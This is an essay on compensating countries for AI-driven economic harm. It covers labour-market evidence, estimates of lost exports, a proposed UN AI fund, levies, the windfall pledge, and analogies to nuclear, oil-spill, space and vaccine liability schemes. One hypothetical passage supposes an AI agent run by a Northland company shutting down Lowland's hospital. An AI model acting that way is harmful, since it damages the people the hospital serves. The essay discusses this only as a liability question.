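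In mid-2026 a UN panel on AI warned that the technology's rapid spread might worsen inequality between countries because adoption is growing unevenly (*Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, Irish Examiner, 2026). A country that exports services could plausibly lose contracts to AI abroad before its own firms learn to profit from the technology. But the panel warned about what may happen, and a country claiming compensation would need to show a measured loss.

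### What American payrolls can and cannot settle

The United States has far better data than most service exporters, yet economists there still disagree about whether AI has reduced employment among young people. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. It sorts occupations by how much of the work AI can do, with software development and customer service scoring high.

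Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed after late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. The study compared exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month, so a company-wide cutback caused by higher interest rates would affect both groups and drop out of the comparison. An August 2026 update to the study found no widespread displacement, but put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

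Remote work is another possible explanation. Jobs that a language model can partly do are mostly jobs that people can do from home, and the pandemic moved many of them out of the office. Beginners learn a lot from the people sitting near them. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large American company received more comments on their code when they sat near their teammates, an advantage that disappeared when the offices closed. If beginners are harder to train remotely, a firm will prefer to hire experienced people. That would also reduce the number of young workers in exposed jobs within the same firm, so the comparison that removes the effect of interest rates does not remove the effect of remote work.

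Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, and they still found the gap when they repeated the analysis without occupations that people can do remotely. This is a fair answer, though it leaves out many of the office jobs that the argument is about. Evidence from Denmark is less alarming. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official pay records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in the first two years.

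The American gap has kept widening long after the offices closed, so AI probably explains some of it, but no one has shown how much.

The two explanations have opposite implications for a country that exports services. If American firms stopped hiring beginners because AI does the work, they will also need fewer people in Manila. But if they stopped because they had got used to managing people remotely, some of the jobs may have moved to Manila. A claimant country that cited the fall in American hiring as proof of harm could have gained jobs from it.

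### A $6 billion gap

Suppose a country called Eastland, much larger than Lowland, earned $24 billion five years ago by selling office services abroad. If the industry had kept growing at 6 per cent a year, its exports would now be about $32 billion. They are $26 billion, about $6 billion less.

Economists might estimate AI's part in this by separating the services that AI does well, such as answering routine enquiries, from those it does badly, such as settling complicated insurance disputes. Suppose the routine services account for $4 billion of the shortfall and the complicated ones for $2 billion. AI can't explain much of the $2 billion, which probably reflects weak demand or a strong currency. If AI explains all of the $4 billion, it caused two-thirds of the shortfall. But weak demand must have affected routine services as well, and some of those contracts went to countries with lower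 wages. If these causes account for half of the $4 billion, AI caused a third of the shortfall. Eastland's loss from AI is therefore between $2 billion and $4 billion a year.

That range assumes the 6 per cent rate is correct. The other side's lawyer would choose a slower rate, and Eastland's might choose a faster one.

| Growth expected without AI | Expected exports | Gap | If AI explains a third | If AI explains two-thirds |
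|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | $29.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 6% a year | $32 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 8% a year | $35.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion |

The highest figure is almost six times the lowest, although nobody disputes the $26 billion. Climate scientists also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but they can test their models against a century of weather. Economists have no comparably tested model of world trade without chatbots. The least certain step in Callahan and Mankin's estimates of heat damage was the one from temperature to income, and nearly every step in estimating harm from AI is similarly uncertain.

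The loss to Eastland's people and treasury is smaller than the loss of exports. Losing $3 billion in exports, the middle figure, would eliminate about 140,000 jobs if revenue per worker is the same as in the Philippines. If wages make up 60 per cent of the industry's costs and the government collects a fifth of them in taxes, the treasury would lose about $360 million a year while it has more unemployed people to support. The loss would shrink over time as some of those workers found other jobs.

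### Who would get the bill?

Suppose the $3 billion loss is proved, and $2 billion of it was lost when foreign clients closed their Eastland call centres and installed AI. The other $1 billion was lost because Eastland's own outsourcing firms started using AI, employed fewer people and charged their clients less to keep the contracts.

At least three parties contributed to this. A developer built the model, a client firm decided to use it instead of people, and in the second case a local firm did the same. Suppose that for every $10 a client stopped paying Eastland, the client paid the developer $2 and kept $8. Each party's share of the bill then depends on the principle used to divide it.

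| Who pays | Developers | Client firms | Eastland's own firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever built the technology | $3 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Whoever decided to replace the workers | $0 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Whoever kept the money | $0.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $0 |

The first rule resembles the case against the oil companies, whose totals in Callahan and Mankin's study include emissions from fuel their customers burned. Its practical advantage is that there are only a few frontier developers. But in this example the developers receive $400 million and would owe $3 billion, and none of them chose to close a call centre.

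Charging whoever decided to replace the workers fits the usual idea of responsibility better, but it would mean pursuing thousands of banks, airlines and shops for a small amount each. Eastland's own companies would also owe a third of the bill, even though they might have lost the contracts altogether if they had kept all their staff.

The last rule seems the fairest of the three to both pioneering and imitating industries because it follows the gain, but the gain is hard to keep. Competition would soon force many clients to pass their savings on as lower prices, so after a few years much of the $2.6 billion would go to shoppers in Northland, and some to shoppers in Eastland.

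A "but for" test would not help much. A call centre replaced by AI would probably have closed even if a particular developer had never existed, because the client could have bought a similar model from a competitor. Every developer could truthfully argue this, so the test would rule out all of them as causes. Climate defendants make a similar argument, but each tonne of emissions adds to the warming, so removing one emitter always reduces the harm a little.

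### There is no tonne of AI

Emissions can be added up because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Under common rules, developed countries report their emissions to the UN every year and other countries usually every two years, though the least developed countries and small island states may report less often. Negotiators still disagree about the date from which emissions should count and who is responsible for those from traded goods, but they work from the same data. AI has no common unit or national inventory, but three substitutes are possible.

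Computing power is the most physical of them, and can in principle be measured as the number of operations that processors carry out. But engineers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations, so the count does not correspond to a fixed amount of capability, let alone harm. Much computing power also goes to uses that displace no one in Eastland, such as weather forecasting or research. And a company based in one country may use processors in a second to serve customers in a third, so a national total would need a rule like the one for traded steel.

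Revenue is easier to check because accountants already audit it, and it gives some indication of what a company could afford. But it is a poor measure of harm. A developer that halves its price may double the number of call centres that close while its revenue stays the same, and a developer that gives its model away has no revenue from it.

Usage is the closest of the three to the activity that does the damage. Companies already count the tokens, or fragments of words, that their models read and write. But a thousand tokens might handle a complaint that a worker in Eastland used to answer or help a student in Northland with an essay, so the count doesn't distinguish harmful use from harmless use. Companies would also have to disclose what their customers do, which many of those customers would resist.

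The choice of measure makes a large difference to what a company owes. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download might account for 20 per cent of the computing power behind the leading models, 40 per cent of the use and none of the revenue. Its share of a $3 billion bill would be $600 million by computing power, $1.2 billion by use and nothing by revenue.

Nobody could establish the 40 per cent, either. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can run and alter it on their own machines. The developer then has no record of who uses the model or for what, as with Tran's medical chatbot. Outsourcing firms in Eastland might use such a model because it is free to license.

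A fund could still set contributions by revenue as a convention, just as Vanuatu's 1991 formula used national income without treating it as a cause of flooding. Such a rule would have to be justified by contributors' ability to pay, because revenue does not show who caused the harm.

### Is losing business a harm at all?

Developers and their governments have a more basic objection, which is that their customers lawfully bought a cheaper service, and losing business to a competitor is not a wrong. In 1410, English judges gave no remedy to two Gloucester schoolmasters who sued a rival for opening a school in the town and driving down the fees they could charge. Without a similar rule, every successful business would owe money to the ones it displaced.

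Eastland is in a weak position to dispute this, because it gained its call centres in the same way. Thousands of people in Northland lost their jobs when clients moved the work to Eastland, and Eastland did not compensate them. If AI companies owe Eastland for the 140,000 jobs, it is hard to see why Eastland doesn't owe something to the towns that had those jobs before.

The objection is right as an answer to a liability claim. A state is responsible only if it breaches an obligation, and no rule obliges Northland to protect another country's export market from a better product.

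Companies may have done wrong in how they built the product. Australian rights holders accuse AI companies of training models abroad on Australian material without consent, and the government has refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law, telling them to negotiate licences. Eastland might make a similar complaint if developers had used recordings of its call-centre workers to train the systems that replaced them. Such a claim would be far easier to bring than one about a missing $3 billion, because it would concern identifiable material and a price that the parties can negotiate. But the money would go to the owners of the recordings, who are probably the client or the outsourcing firm, not the workers.

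The case for a payment without liability is better. Economists defend open competition partly because the winners gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Within one country, this happens to some extent. Northland taxes its profitable companies and pays unemployment benefit to the people they displaced. The United States ran a special programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, without anyone claiming that importing was wrong. When AI moves income from Eastland to Northland, however, the profits are taxed in one country while the unemployed live in the other, and the two countries share no treasury. This is a good reason for a transfer that doesn't depend on fault. But it applies equally to jobs lost to container shipping or to cheaper labour elsewhere, so Eastland would have to explain why AI losses justify a fund when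 those did not. The explanation might be that AI losses are faster and larger, but so far this does not appear in the export figures.

The other objection is that AI also benefits Eastland. Its hospitals get help reading scans, its small firms get cheap software and translation, and its farmers can ask for advice in their own language. Callahan and Mankin left out the benefits of fossil fuels because customers had already paid for them. That reason is weaker for AI, because many people pay little or nothing to use it and a large part of the benefit never becomes revenue for anyone.

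Suppose Eastland loses $3 billion in exports, the displaced workers find other work worth $1 billion, and AI saves the country's firms and households $1.5 billion. The net loss is $500 million, a sixth of the export loss. If the savings were $2.5 billion, Eastland would have a net gain of $500 million.

If Eastland as a whole is richer, its government can tax the firms that gained and help people who lost out, such as a 45-year-old call-centre supervisor who now drives a taxi, and other countries have little reason to pay. The claim on foreign money is strongest where exports fall sharply and few people at home can use AI because the internet is slow, the electricity fails or the models work badly in the local language. The UN panel's warning about uneven adoption concerns these countries. They also tend to have the worst statistics, so they would find it hardest to prove a loss.

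## Who would pay into a fund for AI harm?

If a fund paid without establishing blame, Eastland would not have to prove who cost it $3 billion a year in exports, but someone would still have to put money into the fund. No government appears to have proposed a fund for AI harm modeled on the climate fund. The closest idea under discussion at the United Nations is a voluntary fund of up to $3 billion, which would not compensate countries for AI harm.

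### What countries asked for in Geneva

Governments had a chance to discuss compensation for AI harm on 6 and 7 July 2026, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most companies, academics and civil society groups ranked safety first.

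The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) comes closest to a complaint about harm. The centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told delegates that those countries face "unequal, differentiated and multidimensional impacts" on their workers and economies. It asked for digital skills, support for a just transition, a fair share of AI's benefits and the UN's proposed fund, but the statement does not contain the words "compensation" or "liability".

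The South Centre also wants governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, and developing countries to benefit from its use. Companies would then owe something like a royalty, which countries could claim more firmly than aid. But the money would go to countries with valuable data, which may not be the ones that AI harms.

According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the two ambassadors who chaired the dialogue saw emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these areas concerns payment for harm.

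One reason poor countries might not seek compensation for AI harm is that they want more AI, whereas the small islands that asked for climate compensation in 1991 wanted lower emissions. A minister who hopes an American company will build a data centre in the capital is unlikely to start by asking for compensation.

### What $3 billion would buy

The idea of a UN fund came from a panel of experts who recommended in 2024 that governments "put a floor under the AI divide". Secretary-General António Guterres developed the idea in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), suggesting an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion in a New Delhi speech attended by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

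The money would help the least equipped countries reach what Guterres calls a minimum irreducible capacity. Each would get some trained people, some computing power, data sets in local languages, existing models to adapt, and help writing a national strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. UN officials sort countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would try to move a group of countries from the bottom tier to the next within two to four years, and could then close.

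Lowland would probably be in the bottom tier. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands, Lowland would get about $33 million. That could pay for a small computing centre and several years of university courses, and some of the graduates might later help detect intrusions into the hospital's network.

But Lowland would receive this money because it has little AI, and it would receive the same amount if AI had never harmed it. Eastland has lost far more than Lowland, but it would probably be too advanced for the first grants because it has universities, software companies and data centres. The fund would therefore provide access rather than compensation. Guterres says that governments must retrain workers whose jobs automation affects, but Eastland would have to pay for the retraining itself.

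No government or company appears to have pledged money yet. Guterres was still calling for the fund in Shanghai in July 2026 and said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites $258.7 billion in venture capital for AI companies in 2025, and the whole fund would cost little more than 1 per cent of that.

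Guterres told the New Delhi audience that $3 billion was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN India. This is true only of companies with more than $300 billion in annual revenue, such as Amazon and Apple. Most companies that sell only AI have much less revenue.

In the 2025 report he suggests that a group of large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would have to process $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower rate. He calls the contribution "donation-based rather than taxation-based", but the best example among his models is a tax on airline tickets, which has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. France and other governments imposed it by law, and airlines could not opt out.

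### Why a whole country could lose

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue for larger transfers in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Over the past half century, many poor countries have grown by selling goods and services that rely on cheap labour. If machines can do the same work, its world price falls. Countries that buy the work gain, while countries that sell it may become poorer in absolute terms even though the world as a whole has become richer. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a few companies tend to dominate AI markets, so the profits collect in the countries where those companies are based.

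A country that loses from AI can't tax winners who live abroad, so it may need transfers from the countries that gain, or new international tax and competition rules with a similar effect.

Their argument partly explains why AI might justify a fund when container shipping did not. Cheap shipping brought factories to poor countries with low wages, while AI could close off the way those countries have been catching up. But they show only that a country could lose overall. A finance minister in Northland could accept all of this and still point out that Eastland's exports are growing and that estimates of its loss range from $1.1 billion to $6.2 billion a year.

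### Taxing the gains

If transfers are due, the states where the frontier developers are headquartered are the natural payers, because they can already tax the profits. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, said that "the frontier developers are basically concentrated in two countries," meaning the United States and China (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

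Suppose the AI developers in Northland together have $100 billion of revenue and $20 billion of profit a year. A 20 per cent tax on profits brings in $4 billion, and the government could give $1 billion of that to a fund without raising anyone's taxes. Northland's banks and airlines also gain when they replace foreign call centres with AI, but those gains are part of their ordinary profits. To collect more tax on them, the government would have to raise the general rate or guess how much of each company's profit came from AI.

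Governments have already tried to share taxes on technology companies, with little success. From 2021 they negotiated a plan, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals in the places where their customers are. The OECD estimated that this would raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year. The plan could not work without the United States, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force there. It would have done little for Eastland anyway, because Eastland was harmed by losing customers abroad and has few AI users at home.

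Eastland could tax foreign AI services by itself. If its people and firms spend $500 million a year on them, a 3 per cent tax would raise $15 million, mostly from Eastlanders. India abolished its 6 per cent levy on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025, and Canada withdrew its digital services tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks over it. If India and Canada could not keep their taxes, a smaller country would find it very hard to keep one.

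### A levy on revenue or computing power

Governments could instead agree to charge the developers directly. A levy of 1 per cent on $100 billion of yearly revenue would raise $1 billion, so replacing Eastland's $3 billion export loss in full would take a levy of 3 per cent. If nine other countries had each lost as much, compensating all ten in full would take 30 per cent, which is more than the developers' profit.

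The sums don't match because the developers received only a small part of what Eastland lost, about $400 million in the earlier example. Most of the rest stayed with their customers. If developers raised their prices to cover a levy, those customers would pay it indirectly. That seems fair for a bank that has closed a call centre, but much less fair for a student in Lowland. The fund could exempt sales in the poorest countries and lose little revenue, since people there buy so little.

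A charge on computing power would also reach developers that give their models away, because they still need processors to train them. If the world's AI companies each year run 10 million advanced processors for 8,000 hours each, a charge of 1.25 cents an hour would raise $1 billion. Renting such a processor costs a few dollars an hour, so the charge would add less than 1 per cent. It would also fall on harmless uses, and some companies would move their data centres to countries that did not take part. Collecting the money from the few companies that design the processors would make the charge harder to avoid.

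The United States has shown that a government can collect a charge on AI chip sales. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, to sell one of its advanced chips to China on condition that the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. That rate is far higher than a compensation fund would need, but the money goes to the US Treasury.

### The windfall pledge

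*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies sign a commitment to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. Companies would sign before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The threshold depends on the size of the world economy. In the illustrative schedule, a company donates nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

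With world output of $120 trillion, a company would start to owe money once its annual profit passed $120 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 and would have owed nothing. A company that made a profit of $1.8 trillion would owe about $131 billion, including $120 billion from the 20 per cent band.

The main reason to think companies might agree to the pledge is that few boards expect such profits, so signing costs very little. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that American company law would probably allow it, since courts give directors wide discretion over donations. But the pledge is a poor source of compensation because payments depend on developers' profits, not on the harm countries suffer. If five developers compete hard, prices fall, Eastland's clients switch to AI sooner, and no developer reaches the threshold, so Eastland gets nothing from the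 pledge.

The table applies each method to the same developers, with $100 billion of revenue and $20 billion of profit between them.

| Method | Raised in a year | Share of Eastland's $3 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Donation of 0.05% of sales, the UN's higher rate | $50 million | 2% |
| Levy of 1% of revenue | $1 billion | 33% |
| Levy of 3% of revenue | $3 billion | 100% |
| A quarter of a 20% tax on profits | $1 billion | 33% |
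| Windfall pledge | $0 | 0% |

A pledge to share profits can also fail once large profits look likely. In 2019 OpenAI capped what its early investors could earn at 100 times their stake and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, after pressure from investors, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the company and a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That is still worth a great deal, but OpenAI dropped its original promise after only six years, before any windfall had arrived.

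### What the companies have offered

The laboratories' proposals for sharing the gains from AI are mostly domestic. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to Axios that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the American government for redistribution. On $100 billion of revenue, that would be $3 billion, the same as Eastland's loss. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic implications* (2025) lists taxes on computing and on the text that models produce, and national funds that would own shares in AI, which are also domestic measures. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes, chiefly to the United States, a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI's growth.

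Money that crosses borders pays for access or research. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million to bring AI tools to clinics in Africa, starting with Rwanda. OpenAI's non-profit has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks, both of which could benefit people in exposed countries. But under the company's OpenAI for Countries programme, governments that want help with data centres would also invest in its American-led building project, so some of the money would flow towards the United States.

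None of this is surprising. American voters and legislators can regulate the laboratories, and Eastland's can't.

### Why would anyone agree?

Climate donors had several motives. Some ministers accepted that their countries had done most of the damage. The European Union wanted an agreement at a failing conference, and the United Arab Emirates wanted the next one, which it hosted, to succeed. Rich countries also needed poor ones in the climate treaty, because cuts in Europe achieve little if emissions rise everywhere else. Even so, donors pledged only $822 million in three years, although scientists can measure the harm.

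The United States held out longest because the phrase "loss and damage" implied a debt, as The New Republic's *The Big Riddle of the U.N. Climate Conference* explains. When the committee designing the fund reached agreement in Abu Dhabi in 2023, the State Department regretted that the text did not describe donations as voluntary, according to TRT World's *Stage set for conflict at COP28*. The name "AI harm fund" would alarm the same officials. "Capacity-building" does not imply a debt, which may be one reason Guterres chose it.

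He also appeals to self-interest. In the 2025 report he calls building AI capacity an investment "in shared prosperity" rather than charity, because neglected regions would become new markets. A developer would gain future customers from a computing centre in Lowland, but hardly any from a cheque to Eastland's redundant call-centre staff. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to pay for access, but it cannot be counted on to make them pay for harm.

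Bargaining power might work better. Developers want to sell in large markets such as India and Brazil, and the states that host them want minerals, sites for data centres and prompt reports when a model does something dangerous. Several large countries acting together could require developers that sell there to pay into the fund. Eastland might have some influence in such a group. Lowland would have very little, as it did in the climate talks until the bigger developing countries took up its cause.

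With only two main host states, each payer can watch the other closely, and neither can go unnoticed among forty others. But the climate fund survived the American withdrawal from its board because many other donors remained, and an AI fund that lost the United States would lose most of its likely income. Tran expects the rivalry with China to make agreements on liability or insurance difficult, since each side mistrusts the other and has reasons to leave foreigners with the cost of its risks. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries are moving further apart. Politicians who opposed a 1 per cent levy could easily claim that it would decide the technological race, though it would hardly do so.

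The rivalry could also lead each side to offer training, cheap models and data centres to countries it wants as friends. This aid would come with conditions, and countries that neither side was courting would get none.

### Public losses and private profits

Tran objects that if the host states agreed to pay from their treasuries, taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. She is not against paying victims without proof of fault, which many legal scholars support for AI, but she worries about who guarantees the payments. Governments had a good reason to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits during the pandemic, because everyone gained from fast vaccination. But private companies mostly build AI for commercial gain, and a public guarantee could make them less careful. It could also encourage governments to relax their rules, if somebody else would pay for the accidents.

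The climate fund can be criticized for the same reason. Its donors are overwhelmingly governments, and the oil companies in Callahan and Mankin's table have no duty to contribute.

The simplest option is a levy on the AI industry. This removes the burden on taxpayers, but a flat levy gives each company little reason to be careful, because careful and reckless companies pay the same rate. At 1 per cent, a developer with $20 billion of revenue would pay $200 million a year. If the rate doubled after a serious incident, the developer would pay another $200 million a year, which is enough for its board to take seriously.

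Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it. If levy rates were based on past incidents, companies would have a new reason to conceal them. To discourage this, the surcharge for concealing an incident would have to be much larger than the surcharge for having one, and someone outside the company would need access to its logs.

The fund could also pay first and recover the money afterwards. Say an AI agent run by a Northland company shuts down Lowland's hospital and causes $10 million of harm. The fund pays Lowland within weeks, takes over its legal claim and sues the company for the money, using lawyers Lowland could not afford. Companies would resist this, and might offer to contribute only if the fund gave up the right to sue. Exposed countries should be wary of that offer, because it would give developers advance protection from lawsuits, which climate donors did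 not get by paying into their fund.

Recovering the money in this way does not help with Eastland's lost exports, because there is no careless company to sue. In that case, the complaint about private profits is about how gains and losses are distributed, and the answer is to tax whoever gained.

Tran accepts public money where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, for example by running the AI system or developing it with a company. That exception covers more than it may seem to, because Northland's army and ministries buy AI systems, its treasury taxes the profits, and its diplomats resist other countries' attempts to tax them. A state that does all this has some reason to pay alongside its companies. Tran suggests borrowing the layered system used for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers pay first, a national pool covers what they cannot,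 and governments together guarantee the rest.

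## Do other international compensation schemes fit AI harm better?

The layered nuclear system that Tran suggests borrowing is one of several schemes that pay under rules governments agreed on before the harm happened. Others cover oil spills, falling satellites, vaccine injuries and, inside the European Union, mass redundancies. Claimants under these schemes broadly know in advance who will pay and what they have to prove, whereas Lowland does not know this about the climate fund. But most of the schemes cover accidents, and Eastland's loss of $3 billion in exports was not caused by one.

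### Nuclear accidents

In the Paris Convention of 1960, western European governments agreed to strict liability for nuclear accidents, which means that a plant's operator must pay for damage even if it did nothing wrong. Victims can sue only the operator, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. A farmer whose milk becomes radioactive has to prove that the radiation came from the plant and what it cost him, but he doesn't have to show who was at fault. He must normally sue in the country where the accident happened. He generally has ten years to claim for property losses, while people who fall ill may have thirty.

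The operator must carry insurance, and a second treaty, the Brussels Supplementary Convention, adds public money in case the damage is larger. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020) describes three layers of funding. The operator provides at least €700 million. The state where the plant stands then brings the total to €1.2 billion, normally by paying up to €500 million. If that is not enough, all the member states provide another €300 million, sharing the cost by a formula like the one Vanuatu copied in 1991.

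If an accident in Northland did €2 billion of damage, the victims would get only €1.5 billion. The public money is only for victims in countries that have joined the Brussels convention, so Lowland would have to be a member. The Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the 2004 protocol gives 1 January 2022 as the date when the present, higher limits took effect, almost 18 years after governments adopted them.

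The United States has its own system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance, for which a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country pays up to $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, that adds about $15 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The report also says no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the whole $15 billion would take more than six years.

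American insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, including litigation costs and living expenses for evacuated families. No American nuclear accident has yet caused more damage to the public than private insurance covers. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, far more than such insurance would cover, and the Japanese government had to provide funding.

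None of these treaties helped the victims of Chernobyl in 1986. The Soviet Union had joined no nuclear liability treaty and had no special law on compensation for nuclear damage. Legal experts told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*) that other countries had little prospect of recovering anything, although the Kremlin might pay to improve its image. It did not, and no state obtained compensation. Julia Schwartz, then head of legal affairs at the Nuclear Energy Agency, wrote twenty years later that victims abroad had to rely on ordinary law or on the political will of their own governments. Britain, for example, compensated hill farmers who could not sell their sheep.

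Governments responded by linking the Paris Convention with its worldwide counterpart, the Vienna Convention, and by raising the limits. They also considered a treaty that would make states liable for nuclear damage, but came to think that a shared top-up fund might make it unnecessary. The legal duty therefore stayed mainly on operators.

Even the improved treaties have gaps that would matter to Lowland. *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006) criticises them for paying only for measures actually taken to restore the environment and for lost income from using it. If a wetland can't be restored, the treaties pay nothing for its value to wildlife or to later generations. Nuclear law therefore compensates non-economic loss little better than the climate fund does.

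### Oil spills

A tanker's owner is strictly liable for oil the ship spills, up to a limit that rises with the ship's size, and must carry insurance for that amount. Victims can sue the insurer directly. Member countries must enforce the insurance requirement in their own ports, even against ships registered in countries outside the scheme.

If a spill costs more than the shipowner's liability limit, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay the rest, up to a ceiling. Their money comes from companies in member countries that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, mainly refineries, which pay by the tonne. A Japanese refinery's contribution can therefore help compensate fishermen in another country. The standard fund brings the total compensation available for one spill to about $280 million, and a supplementary fund raises it to about $1 billion for countries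 that have also joined that fund.

Since 1978 the funds have dealt with about 150 spills and paid several hundred million pounds, a better record than any of the nuclear treaties has. When the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, however, the governments affected expected losses of about €1 billion, but compensation was capped at €171.5 million, so the fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each accepted claim. Governments created the supplementary fund partly to fix this problem, as they acknowledged in its preamble (reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, 2004).

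The United States never joined the funds, and China joined only for Hong Kong. The funds operate without them because importers in the member countries pay, whichever country produced the oil.

### Falling satellites

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes states liable, not companies. If a satellite falls on a farm, the state that launched it must pay for the damage whether or not it was at fault, and the amount has no cap. A state is also liable when a private company launches from its territory. The injured state makes the claim through diplomats. If the two sides can't agree within a year, either can ask for a claims commission, but its award is binding only if both agreed to that beforehand.

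Canada is the only country to have claimed under the convention. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on finding and removing it, and claimed about C$6 million. Although nobody disputed whose satellite it was, the Soviet Union took until 1981 to agree to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim, and did not admit liability.

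### Vaccines and redundancies

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme COVAX ran a no-fault compensation scheme for people in 92 poorer countries, which paid victims from a pooled fund without deciding who was to blame. Donors financed it through a levy of ten cents a dose. Claimants needed medical evidence that a COVAX vaccine had probably caused a death or a lasting serious injury. For a death, the family received roughly twelve times the country's average annual income per person. People who accepted the money gave up the right to sue. Tran argues that such schemes can reach victims in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. There is little public information on how many people the COVAX scheme has paid.

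The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers, which began in 2007, is the closest existing scheme to a payment for lost jobs. A government can apply when a company and its suppliers lay off at least 200 workers within four months, or when a region loses that many jobs in one industry within six. The EU pays 60 to 85 per cent of the cost of retraining, job-search help and similar support, but does not replace lost wages. The fund has offered about €700 million for around 170,000 workers, or roughly €4,000 each.

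Until 2021 a government had to show that globalisation or a financial crisis had caused the redundancies. The EU then dropped this requirement, and a government now only has to show that the jobs were lost. The cause of a factory closure was often as hard to isolate as the cause of Eastland's missing exports.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who pays | Ceiling | Proof required | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
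| Paris and Brussels conventions | Nuclear accident in a member state | Operator, then its state, then all members | €1.5 billion | Damage from the accident | No major accident so far |
| Price-Anderson Act | US nuclear accident | Insurers, then all reactor owners | About $16 billion | Damage from the accident | $71 million after Three Mile Island |
| Oil funds | Tanker spill | Shipowner, then oil importers | About $280 million or $1 billion | Damage from the oil | Several hundred million pounds |
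| Space convention | Damage by a space object | Launching state | None | Damage from the object | C$3 million, once |
| COVAX scheme | Death or serious injury | Levy on doses, from donors | Fixed formula per person | Medical evidence | Little published |
| EU fund for displaced workers | 200 redundancies | EU budget, with the member state | Yearly budget | That the jobs have gone | About €700 million |

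### Insurance that developers must buy

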